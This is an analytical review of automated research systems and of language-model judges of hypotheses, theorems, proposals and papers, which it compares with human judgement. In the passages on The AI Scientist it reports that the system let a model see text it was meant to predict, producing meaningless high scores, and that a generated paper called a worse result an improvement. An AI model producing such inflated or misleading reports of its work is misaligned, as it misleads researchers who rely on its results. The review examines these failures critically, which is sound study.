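Agarwal and colleagues tested the reward by keeping the tree search but replacing Bayesian surprise with direct ratings. The program repeatedly asked the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, and used the share of "yes" answers as the reward. They pooled 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets and had three people assess each one.

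| Reward used in the search | Finds that surprised people | Interest (0 to 1) | Usefulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model's rating of surprise | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model's rating of interest | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model's rating of usefulness | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The gap in the first column is much too large to be due to chance. It suggests that asking a model whether something is surprising is a poor way to find out, and that comparing its answers before and after a test works far better.

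Agarwal and colleagues recruited the participants through Prolific, a website for paid survey work. They required a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics, computing, engineering or natural science, but not knowledge of the dataset's subject. The paper's abstract calls the participants "domain experts", but Majumder and Agarwal (2025), in *AutoDS*, the system's first public announcement, describe them more accurately as annotators with STEM degrees. The participants typically spent 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses, or about a minute on each.

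Participants who said they knew the subject well were surprised by 62% of the findings, so the result doesn't depend on people who knew nothing about it. The figures for low and medium familiarity were 64% and 66%. The overall figure of 67% is higher than all three, so it can't be a simple average of them, and Agarwal and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The survey asked people how likely they thought each hypothesis was and whether it was useful or interesting, but not whether they were surprised. The researchers apparently inferred surprise by comparing the participants' beliefs with the system's results. If so, the 67% means that people had guessed differently, not that the evidence convinced them.

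Bayesian surprise agreed so well with the participants partly because it selects cases in which the result contradicted GPT-4o's first guess, and educated people often share GPT-4o's guesses. The direct questions were about the hypothesis itself and didn't use that contradiction. The agreement is useful because a search that surprised only GPT-4o would mostly fill gaps in GPT-4o's knowledge. But a coding error that reversed a result would surprise both GPT-4o and the participants.

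The average ratings of interest lay between 0.73 and 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 meant unsure. When the search rewarded the model's rating of interest, people found the resulting hypotheses no more interesting than the rest. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest has no clear meaning, so an automatic measure of it is unlikely to be a useful guide.

A more mundane explanation is that the participants seem to have rated each hypothesis without knowing the result, since one question was whether "knowing the truth value" could be useful to them. The surprise lies in the result, so it would not have affected their ratings. The standard prompt also calls for a "creative and interesting" experiment, so the hypotheses may have been about equally interesting whichever reward the search used. Adding some deliberately dull hypotheses to the survey would have shown whether the participants rated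 any of them lower.

Under either explanation, rewarding interest made no measurable difference in this study. OMNI's judge had the easier job of rejecting near-copies of tasks an agent could already do. Choosing the more interesting of two reasonable hypotheses about household savings requires a finer distinction, and a search that rewards that choice may be following noise. But Bayesian surprise didn't raise interest either, so this study gives no reason to treat it as a measurable substitute for interest.

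### What the code test certifies

A correct analysis shows either that a pattern is present in a particular dataset or that the chosen method failed to find it there. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, two annotators checked 175 experiments on one dataset, about body weight and income, and judged about 98.6% of the designs valid and 98% of the implementations faithful to the plan. These figures are high, but the annotators were co-authors of the paper. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that the model sometimes introduces attributes the dataset doesn't contain, which could produce false findings without human oversight.

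A pattern found in a dataset may not exist outside it. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. If the program tests 500 hypotheses at this level on a dataset with no real relationships, it should still find about 500 × 0.05 = 25 significant results. If the tests were independent, the chance of finding none would be less than one in a hundred billion.

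This calculation shows how easily a long run can produce convincing findings from noise, but it doesn't estimate AutoDiscovery's actual error rate. Real datasets contain real relationships, many of the tests overlap, and the model reads the whole output instead of applying a 5% cut-off.

The two standard protections are to demand stronger evidence from each test, for example a threshold of 0.05/500 = 0.0001, or to search one part of the data and test the findings on a part held back, where only about one of the 25 flukes would be significant again. Agarwal and colleagues describe neither held-out data nor a correction across the 500 tests. In one of their printed examples, the code seems to adjust for the few tests within a single experiment, but not for the other 499 experiments. Majumder, Linak and colleagues later followed up one lead about breast cancer in *Surprisal-based large language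 models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer*, looking for the same pattern in a second group of patients.

Rewarding surprise probably makes the problem worse. Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026), which launched a hosted version of the system, describes unexpected results as those "most likely to represent genuine discoveries", but they are also more likely to be mistakes. Suppose a test detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect. If 100 of 500 hypotheses are true, it finds 80 of them and 20 false positives, so a fifth of the significant results are false. If only 10 are true, it finds 8 and about 25 false positives, so three quarters are false. Hypotheses that a well-informed model rates as unlikely are more like the second group.

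The tree search can then build on a fluke. A surprising finding raises the score of its branch, so the model proposes related hypotheses, and the program tests them on the same rows. If the older women in a sample happen to have unusually high savings, several hypotheses about age, sex and money will appear to confirm one another.

In most of the surprises in the experiments, the model first accepted a hypothesis and then rejected it. The main danger in these cases is that the dataset is too small to reveal a real effect. One published example uses data from 80 brain donors to test whether education changes how test scores fall as Alzheimer's disease spreads through the brain. The estimated effect was close to zero, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.34 to 0.33 points per year of education per stage of disease. At either end of that interval, eight more years of education would change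 the decline over four stages by more than ten points on a 30-point test. A model could easily treat this largely inconclusive result as evidence against an effect of education.

### Finds that earlier finds had already implied

AutoDiscovery collects the model's first guess without showing it what the search has already found, so it can count the same pattern as surprising more than once. For example, if a run finds that heavier people in a survey save less, it may count the same pattern among women as another surprise, and again among people over 40. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (June 2026), Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues measured how much this inflates the number of surprising findings.

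One experiment used AutoDiscovery runs on five datasets, with three runs of 200 hypotheses each, and GPT-5-mini supplied the beliefs. The model made two first guesses for each hypothesis, one without any earlier findings and one with the 25 most similar findings. A finding counted as surprising if the model's average answer after the test differed from its first guess by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Runs averaged 85.1 surprises without the earlier findings and 31.8 fewer with them, a drop of about 37.5%.

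Agarwal and colleagues call these surprises spurious, meaning that earlier finds had already made the result predictable, though it may still be true. The 37.5% is a net figure. When the model saw earlier finds, 53.5% of the original surprises disappeared, but new ones equal to 16% of the original number appeared where those finds had led it to expect the wrong result. The estimate also depends on how the model is given earlier finds. Including all of them removed 28.2 surprises per run, and using a separate memory system removed 23.5. The researchers preferred the method that removed the most, so 37.5% is at the upper end of what they measured.

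They also asked experts in neuroscience and social science to consider hypotheses alongside the five most similar earlier finds. The experts judged that earlier finds substantially implied 13 of the 44 neuroscience hypotheses (30%) and 8 of the 32 social science hypotheses (25%) that AutoDiscovery had counted as surprising. The samples are small, and the paper leaves the details of the study for later. Still, the experts' judgements support the basic complaint, which no longer rests only on GPT-5-mini's answers.

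The obvious remedy is to reward only findings that remain surprising when the model is given the earlier ones. Agarwal and colleagues tried this, and it made almost no difference to how many such findings the search produced. A likely reason is that the reward only helps choose a branch. The program then picks at random from hypotheses the model has already written for that branch, many of which repeat earlier ones.

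They therefore changed how the program picks the next hypothesis:

- It discards near-duplicates of hypotheses it has already tested.
- It asks for the model's first guess with and without the earlier finds, and skips the hypothesis if the two differ by more than 0.2, since the earlier finds then probably give the result away.
- From the remaining candidates, it picks the one least similar on average to its closest predecessors.

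With 500 hypotheses per run, these changes together raised the number of finds that stayed surprising by about 31%, or 41 per run. Discarding duplicates accounts for roughly half of this gain, because the old search with duplicates removed produced only 21 fewer such finds than the full method. The measurement somewhat favours the new method because the program uses GPT-5-mini and the 25 most similar finds to decide which hypotheses to skip, and the researchers used the same model and number of finds to decide what counted as surprising. No outside judge compared the finds from the two searches.

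The last change is essentially novelty search, but it measures similarity instead of distance. The 2025 paper had rejected diversity as an insufficient guide, which may well be true of diversity alone. But within this system, avoiding repetition mattered more than refining the definition of surprise. Removing the diversity rule, the filter or the duplicate check made the improved search's results worse, while switching it back to the old reward hardly changed them.

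### AutoDiscovery in a university class

Students in a materials science class at the University of Washington tried AutoDiscovery on their own research questions in the spring of 2026. The only account of the trial, *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery*, is by Ai2, which makes the tool. Twenty-five teams proposed projects. Course staff and Ai2 researchers chose ten, partly for their potential to produce meaningful findings, and Ai2 describes four. There was no comparison group using other methods, so these are case reports about projects that had a good chance of working.

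Three of the four groups found something they thought worth following up. One group found a correlation suggesting that routine tests might make lithium batteries age faster, but only a controlled experiment could show whether the tests cause the wear. Another group, working with six million polymer simulations, found an apparent exception to a rule about where two ways of estimating an atom's charge disagree most. They traced the rule to its original paper and found no published explanation for the exception.

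A third group was building proteins that switch on in light, which requires inserting a light-sensitive segment in the right place. AutoDiscovery proposed that successful insertions hold the segment at a few strong points instead of many weak ones. The pattern held for every design the group had tested in the laboratory. It also matched a long-established principle of protein binding, which makes it more believable but less novel.

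The fourth group gave AutoDiscovery 24,000 simulated configurations of a nuclear reactor. About half the resulting hypotheses were illogical, and the students considered none worth pursuing. They blamed the simulated data, arguing that the system gauges surprise against real-world measurements. Their explanation has some merit, because a model's expectations come largely from descriptions of the real world, while the patterns in a simulation partly reflect which settings somebody chose to run. But the polymer data also came from simulations, so the simulated data can't be the only reason.

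On a dataset of real reactor measurements, AutoDiscovery produced about 15 leads that might be worth pursuing. Students then had to check whether each made physical sense and compare the strongest with published research. Ai2 doesn't report how many leads passed these checks, or how long this work took compared with analysing the data by hand.

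## Comparing model judges with human judgement

The students at the University of Washington had to sort AutoDiscovery's leads themselves. A language model could do this if it chose roughly the same leads they would. Researchers can test this agreement more easily outside a search, by giving models and people the same theorems or research proposals and comparing their choices.

### Which theorems mathematicians single out

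Mathematicians leave a public record of the theorems they value, so nobody has to ask them. Gangloff used the records in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Gangloff took 237,115 hand-written theorems and noted three ways in which mathematicians had singled some of them out:

- Marked: contributors listed the theorem among the main results at the top of its file (3,205 theorems).
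- Listed: one of four curated lists links to it. They range from a well-known list of 100 famous theorems to the topics of an undergraduate curriculum.
- Named: its documentation calls it by a name, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (1,684 theorems).

The three groups barely overlap. The named group is a little noisy because the search for names also matched phrases such as "key technical lemma", but the results held when Gangloff kept only the 1,098 theorems named after a person.

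Gangloff tried to predict these choices in two ways. The first was a weighted sum of measured features of a theorem, including the lengths of its statement and proof, the longest chain of earlier results beneath it, and how evenly the results it uses are spread over different areas of mathematics. Gangloff used logistic regression to find the weights that best separated singled-out theorems from the rest, then tested them on files that the regression had not used. The second was a model judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which rated each theorem without seeing its name, from 0 for a routine lemma to 9 for a famous landmark.

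The ranking measure, AUROC, is the share of pairs in which the predictor ranks a theorem that mathematicians singled out above one from the same area that they did not. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Predictor | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length divided by statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
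| Later use of the theorem | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All features known once the theorem has a proof | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Those features and the judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The judge is clearly better than chance, but the formula beat it on all three groups. The formula had an advantage, because it learned from examples of the right answers and used the proof as well as the statement. When Gangloff also showed the judge the proofs for about 24,000 theorems, the judge tied with the formula on marked and named results and beat it by 0.045 on the curated lists. Combining the two worked best, so each evidently captures something the other misses.

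A score of 0.813 is less useful than it sounds, because main results make up only about 1.4% of the theorems. In an area with 10,000 theorems and the usual share of main results, about 135 would be marked as main results. On average, the ranking would place about 1,800 unmarked theorems above each of them. A program that used the ranking to choose what to show a mathematician would probably show mostly unmarked theorems.

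Adding later use to the other features changed the scores by at most 0.003. Gangloff takes this as good news for a program that explores, since it can judge a theorem as soon as it has a proof. But later use scored low on its own, which means that mathematicians are only slightly more likely to single out a theorem if many later proofs rely on it. A search that kept only what mathematicians single out could therefore throw away many heavily used lemmas, which are stepping stones to other proofs.

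The judge had the same lead on every curated list. If the lead came from remembering famous statements, it should have been largest on the lists of landmarks and vanished on the undergraduate curriculum. Gangloff concludes that the judge knows the canon, meaning the results that people teach and survey, which no measurement of a single theorem can reveal. Gangloff reached this explanation by ruling out others, and knowing the canon is hard to distinguish from a diffuse sort of memory.

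A separate test makes it less likely that the judge's success in general comes from simple memory. Gangloff tested whether the judge could identify which theorems a research paper's authors had chosen to state in the introduction. The judge scored 0.669 on papers from 2010 to 2018 and slightly higher on 1,418 papers posted after its release, which it cannot have read.

An open-ended search also has to tell a worthwhile result from a slight variation on it, which is why Zhang and colleagues gave OMNI a model judge. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of 1,467 singled-out results, such as special cases and weaker versions. With the trivial variants left out, the judge ranked the original first in 45% of groups, compared with 26% expected by chance. The formula ranked it first in 62%, but mostly because some features measured how well a statement followed from the preceding text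 in the file, which people had written to lead up to the original. Without those features, the formula ranked the original first in 33% of groups in a test where chance would give 21%, and this gain disappeared on types of variant it had not been trained on.

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Gangloff's second judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, both date from 2024, so newer models might do better. The two models' ratings had a correlation of 0.895, so using both in a search would add little independent evidence.

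### What a record of past choices leaves out

Mathematicians' choices have a good deal in common. Gangloff fitted one set of weights to all three groups. These shared weights scored 0.758 on marked results, against 0.783 for weights adapted to that group. Chance is 0.5, so the shared weights kept (0.758 − 0.5)/(0.783 − 0.5), or 91%, of the adapted weights' predictive power above chance. On the other two groups they kept 98% and 99%. Separate weights for each field, such as algebra or probability, did no better than pooled ones. Individual authors' tastes did differ slightly but consistently.

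The shared weights favour a theorem whose proof is long compared with its statement and draws on a deep chain of results from several areas. This rule has obvious exceptions if it is used to guide a search, since Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines and a routine calculation can take many pages.

Gangloff does not call the shared part objective, since people with the same education may have learned to value the same things. To test how far the shared part extends, Gangloff applied Mathlib's weights to Metamath, a library built by another community. Mathlib's weights picked out Metamath's entries from the list of 100 famous theorems almost as well as Metamath's own weights did (0.769 against 0.778). Both libraries were working from the same list, however, which weakens this evidence. Mathlib's weights also failed on Metamath's elementary named laws, such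 as the commutative law, ranking them below ordinary results.

People also single out theorems for reasons other than interest. They cite well-known authors more often, teach results that are easy to prove in class, and refer to dull technical lemmas because their own proofs need them. An interesting theorem in a little-read paper goes unnoticed. Gangloff replies that these distortions affect different groups, so a pattern present in all of them is unlikely to come from any one distortion. That seems right, but the pattern could still come from a bias the groups share, such as a preference for results that resemble those already in textbooks. A search trained on such choices would tend to overlook the unfamiliar results that a search without a fixed goal is meant to find.

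A program can avoid copying past choices by learning its own measure of interest. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues tried this in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025). Their program builds a theory by inventing both definitions and problems. Most of the objects it could define are worthless, and earlier theory-building systems chose among them with hand-written rules. Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model write the rules instead, in a method they call EvoAbstract. In elementary number theory and finite fields, the program discovered concepts significantly better with the learned rules than with hand-written ones.

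Gangloff objects that this system still judges its rules by a single criterion, the production of concepts, and learns them independently of what people select. Producing more concepts does not necessarily mean producing better ones. But Gangloff's results on definitions support part of the approach. Mathlib's contributors marked 2,735 of its 43,306 hand-written definitions as main definitions. Later use was the best guide to which ones they marked, scoring 0.677, compared with 0.609 for the features known in advance and 0.549 for the model judge.

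Mathematicians apparently value a definition for what it makes possible, which no one can tell from the definition alone. A program can gather evidence of this by trying a concept out, but a judge that rates new concepts before they are used has little evidence. Gangloff suggests that an exploring program keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use.

### Choosing between research proposals

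The value of a research proposal, like that of a definition, depends on work nobody has done yet. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built *TASTE*, a test of how well models judge proposals for experiments in AI safety. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. Each researcher first worked alone, then discussed disagreements with a partner and revised the scores.

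The researchers' first scores hardly agreed. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals for the same question, researchers outside that person's discussion pair shared that preference 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not raise the overall figure. Baig and colleagues found clear agreement, at 68%, only for judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion.

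Baig and colleagues therefore left most of the judgements out of the final test. They kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The test counts how often a model picks the proposal that the researcher scored higher. They estimate, from the scores of researchers who had not been in the same discussion, that other experts would agree on 77% of the pairs.

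The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with human judgement on 60% of the 92 pairs, and the worst on about 41%. Random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 19 times in 20, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance. The true uncertainty is larger, because the same proposal can appear in up to ten pairs. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed more reasoning, which suggests that its score was not pure luck.

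The 77% for humans applies only to pairs that one expert found clear-cut. The researchers' unfiltered first judgements showed almost no agreement for a model to match. Baig and colleagues also checked their filters on the same judgements, which may have made the estimate a little high, although they think their way of combining scores makes it slightly low.

The way the proposals were chosen also makes the test harder for models. For each question, the program generated 80 proposals, and graders based on Opus 4.6 helped cut these to three over several rounds. This removed most of the proposals with flaws that a model could easily spot, so models might do much better on the original 80. A search that uses a model judge in every round has the same problem, because the judge soon has to choose among candidates it already rates highly.

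Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on pairs that shared a question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong doubted that either the researchers or the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The complaint seems fair, because the researchers had 90 minutes for the first scoring of 15 proposals, or six minutes each. They could, however, talk to a colleague afterwards.

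Model judges can also be far too generous. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, and one of its comparisons is with experts who read only the proposal. LLaMA-3.3-70B, another open model from 2024, approved every proposal that the experts considered sound and about 95% of those they considered unsound. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 56% of the unsound proposals but also rejected a quarter of the sound ones.

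These figures imply that the experts considered only about a quarter of the proposals sound. So about 27% of the proposals that the model approved with the standard prompt were sound, and about 37% of those it approved with the aggressive one. With either prompt, a search that admitted the ideas this judge approved would fill its archive mostly with unsound ones.

### Ideas before and after someone carries them out

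*TASTE* treats experts' opinions as the right answers. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto tested how reliable such opinions are in two studies of research ideas about language models. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 49 researchers wrote one idea each, and 79 rated ideas without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. On a ten-point scale, the machine's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas averaged 4.84. Many people took this as evidence that language models could already outperform experts at the start of a project.

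Si and colleagues reported two facts that made the result less impressive. First, the program generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed the duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Only about 200 of each 4,000 (5%) were distinct, so generating more soon stopped producing new ones. Second, the human raters often disagreed. When half of them picked out the best and worst ideas, the other half agreed with their choices 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. The best model judge agreed with the raters 53% of the time, slightly less often than the raters agreed with each other.

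The second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first. Si and colleagues assigned the ideas at random, some by machine and some by experts. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a four-page paper, and other experts reviewed the papers blind. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which maps how research projects develop, lists how the average scores changed:

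| Score | Machine ideas | Experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

After the experiments, scores for machine ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures. Average effectiveness fell from an expected 6.00 to 4.13 for machine ideas, and from 4.83 to 4.78 for the experts' ideas. The raters had therefore been wrong to expect machine ideas to work better, but the experts' final lead was not significant, so the study doesn't show that machine ideas were worse.

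Some fall in the scores was likely, because reviewers judge a finished experiment more strictly than a promising plan. But both kinds of idea faced this stricter standard, so it can't explain the difference between them. Si and colleagues also ruled out that the researchers had made the machine ideas worse by changing them. The drop in novelty is the most surprising result, because running an experiment doesn't make an idea less new. Perhaps a vague plan can sound new until someone spells out the details, and then it looks like a method the reviewers already know.

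The study covered only 43 ideas and used a model from 2024, so it is weak evidence about the quality of machine ideas today. Its findings about judges are probably less dated, because the judges were people. Experts who read a well-written proposal overrated it, and they overrated the machine's proposals most. A model judge that agreed perfectly with these experts would have made the same mistake.

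Newer models still seem to have trouble with the concrete part of an idea. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six current models write more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas, using only literature up to 2025, and compared the proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models drew on the literature as diversely as the human authors did and chose similar tasks and methods, but they rarely proposed the same concrete approaches.

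Matching next year's papers is an odd standard for a search meant to find what people overlook, because a truly original proposal would score badly. *IdeaTaste* partly addresses this with a blinded expert review, in which the proposals whose ideas no human paper shared did worst. Machine proposals scored closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind them on expected success. So the unusual ideas were probably weak rather than ahead of their time. But experts in the earlier study were wrong when they forecast this kind of success, and nobody has carried out these proposals.

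### How far agreement with experts goes

Baig and colleagues note that other researchers measure research taste by citations, publication or experimental results. A model could do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, it might be bad at predicting which proposal experts prefer but good at predicting which experiment works. The second ability is more useful for a program that chooses experiments.

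Whether agreement is the right thing to measure depends on what experts disagree about. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions between their researchers and had a model sort the causes of disagreement:

- In 37% of cases, somebody had misread the proposal, found it confusing or ambiguous, or didn't know of relevant earlier work.
- In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases.
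- In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty, or judged these differently.
- The remaining 19% had other causes.

Some disagreements are misunderstandings that more careful reading would clear up, and a model may well be better at that than a busy researcher. Others are about whether a technique carries over to a new setting, which an experiment could settle. A model that sided with most experts before the experiment could be wrong along with them. When people disagree about how much novelty is worth, there may be no fact for an experiment to find. If a laboratory wants a model to choose projects as its own staff would, it should measure how often the model agrees with them.

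High agreement between model and human judges can also come from shared mistakes, since language models learn partly from what experts have written. The Automated Reviewer, which grades papers for The AI Scientist, has this limitation too, because its developers checked it against human reviewers' decisions.

Good agreement in one field also doesn't establish much about another. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model judges vary substantially between tasks and need checking against people each time. Gangloff's judge did fairly well on finished theorems, where the proof was available and mathematicians' choices had a lot in common, but barely beat chance on definitions. A judge that is right somewhat more often than chance can still save a great deal of work in steering a search, provided that something else catches its errors later. Certifying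 a result requires the judge to be right about that particular case, which a rate of agreement with experts can't establish.

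## Putting machine-written papers through peer review

A finished paper gives a judge more evidence than a proposal does, because it reports experimental results. Some conferences publish their decisions, so researchers can compare a model judge's verdicts with those of human reviewers on the same papers. The AI Scientist reports such a comparison and describes sending three of the system's own papers to human reviewers.

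### How The AI Scientist makes a paper

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the system. One modifies a working program that a person supplies, such as code that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. The other writes all its own code. Both do machine-learning research that needs only a computer.

The work begins with an archive of research ideas, and a language model adds variations on them. In the version with supplied code, the model also rates its own proposals from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. Despite instructions to rate cautiously, in one published run the model gave each of its first five ideas an 8 or a 9 for interestingness, and scores that close together can't guide a search much.

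The model then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, for up to ten rounds and discards ideas that are too close to published work. Finding no close match doesn't show that an idea is new, because the model may have searched for the wrong terms.

In the version that writes its own code, the experiments form a tree. Claude Sonnet 4 writes a plan and a program for each new branch. If the program crashes, the system marks the branch as buggy. If it runs, a vision-language model checks the resulting plots, and faults such as missing labels also count as bugs. The system sometimes tries to repair a buggy branch. At other times, GPT-4o uses the working branches' measurements and plots to pick the most promising one to extend. The search first gets a basic version working, then tunes its settings, then carries out the main experiments, and finally runs ablations, which remove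 one component at a time to see what each contributes.

A model then writes the paper from the notes and plots, and the Automated Reviewer grades it.

| Stage | Evaluator | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing ideas | The model that proposed them | Opinion |
| Checking novelty | A model reading search results | Fact if it finds the same idea, otherwise opinion |
| Running code | The computer | Fact: the program ran and gave these numbers |
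| Choosing which experiment to extend | GPT-4o | Opinion about measured results |
| Writing | Formatting checks, and a model that compares figures with captions | Fact about the format, opinion about the rest |
| Reviewing | The Automated Reviewer | Opinion |

The only facts about the research itself come from running the code. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, also finds that coding and running experiments have the strongest checks. But the results can mislead too. In some runs, the system let a language model see part of the text it was supposed to predict, which produced impressive but meaningless scores. One generated paper described a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement" on a measure where lower is better.

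### Testing the Automated Reviewer

The Automated Reviewer uses o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. It writes five reviews under the NeurIPS guidelines, and another call to the model combines them into a decision, as a senior reviewer would. Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with those of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances. They used 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, which may have been in o4-mini's training data along with the decisions on them, and a separate set from 2025, after that training data ended.

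The human baseline comes from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment with two committees. One committee's decisions were treated as correct, and the other's were scored against them.

| | Second human committee | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% | 17% |
| Rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 45% | 52% |

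Balanced accuracy is the average of a reviewer's accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected papers. On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer got 83% of the accepted ones right and 48% of the rejected ones, which averages to about 66%. The human committee had the same average but was more accurate on rejected papers than on accepted ones.

The difference matters because conferences reject most papers. The main ICLR conference accepted 32% of submissions in 2025. At the error rates in the table, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 62 of every 100 submissions, including 35 of the 68 that the conference rejected. The human committee would accept about 27, including 12 of those 68.

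Sakana AI, the company that led the work, nevertheless announced that the reviewer "matches human performance". It also cited the reviewer's F1 score, which was 0.62 on the older papers and 0.67 on those from 2025, compared with 0.49 for the human committee. F1 combines the share of accepted papers that a reviewer also accepts with the share of its acceptances that are correct, so it gives no credit for correct rejections. About 44% of the papers in the 2025 set had been accepted, and a program that accepted every paper would have scored 0.61, so beating 0.49 is not much of an achievement. Lu and colleagues warn that the comparison is inexact because the human and machine figures come from different conferences.

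The leniency also comes partly from the prompt's wording. In a smaller test, adding an instruction to reject when uncertain cut wrong acceptances from 45% to 18% but raised wrong rejections from 15% to 41%. This pattern of errors is close to the human committee's, and balanced accuracy hardly changed. The team kept the original prompt because neither this instruction nor its opposite improved the overall results. The stricter wording would probably have been better for filtering large numbers of machine-written papers.

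Other AI reviewers have had similar trouble. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested one called SAR on 200 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. SAR recommended accepting 76% of the papers the conference had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) looked at 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had both human and AI reviews. When an accepted paper was compared with a rejected one, the human scores ranked the accepted paper higher about 82% of the time, and the AI scores did so about 71% of the time.

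The evidence is more favourable when the task is to write useful comments. At AAAI-26, another large AI conference, a leading model with coding and web-search tools reviewed the submissions in less than a day. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that in a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and reviewers preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. This is compatible with the weaker results on acceptance, because an author can check whether an equation contains the error a review points to, but nobody can check an overall score of 6 in the same way.

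### When the reviewer also measures progress

Lu and colleagues also used the Automated Reviewer to grade papers that The AI Scientist had written with different language models. Papers written with newer models scored higher, and a model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Scores also rose when the system ran more experiments per paper. Sakana AI calls the improvement with newer models a "scaling law" and takes it as strong evidence that future versions will be much more capable.

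Averaging over many papers removes the reviewer's random errors, but not its biases. Newer models write more polished papers, and a reviewer that sees only the finished paper has trouble telling better writing from better research. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites one experiment in which rewording papers without changing their content moved AI review scores, and another in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers. The rising scores show that the papers look better to o4-mini. The research has probably improved too, since newer models write more reliable code, but the scores can't show by how much.

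A later system from the same company provides a partial check. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) gave 70 machine-written papers to the same kind of reviewer and compared its scores with how well each paper's method had performed. When they ranked the papers within each task, the correlation was 0.44. The scores are therefore somewhat related to performance, but performance would account for only about a fifth of the variation in score ranks (0.44² ≈ 0.19). On learned optimisation, one of the five tasks, there was little association.

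Using such a reviewer to choose papers is riskier than using it to compare averages. If 5 of 100 machine-written papers deserved a place at the main conference and the 2025 error rates applied, the reviewer would pass about 4 of those 5 and 49 of the other 95. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 2024 version of The AI Scientist did use the reviewer's scores for selection inside the loop. That reviewer ran on GPT-4o, and *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports a balanced accuracy of 65% on 500 ICLR papers from 2022.

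### Three papers at a workshop

To get an opinion from outside the system, Lu and colleagues submitted three papers to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", an ICLR 2025 workshop on interesting failures in deep learning. Workshops run alongside a conference and have lower standards than the main conference. The organisers had agreed to the trial. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were machine-written, but not which ones.

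One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual bar for acceptance, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted the paper. The team withdrew it, having arranged before the trial to withdraw any machine-written paper that got in. The other two papers did not meet the bar.

Nobody edited the three papers, but the team selected them in stages from 161 ideas, 30 attempts at experiments and 37 drafts. At each stage, team members kept the most promising output, checking among other things whether the code ran and implemented the idea. Lu and colleagues reply that without this filtering the system would have written the same three papers, along with many others at greater cost. That is true, but somebody would then have had to find the three among the others. The AI Scientist also can't yet reliably check that the code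 matches the idea, so the trial tested the system together with its human selectors.

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. At that rate, at least one of three ordinary submissions would be accepted 97% of the time. One acceptance among the three machine-written papers is therefore not evidence that they were better than average, though three papers are too few to show that they were worse. The team judged that one paper met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's. The Automated Reviewer, with its usual prompt, also rated all three below the main conference's standard.

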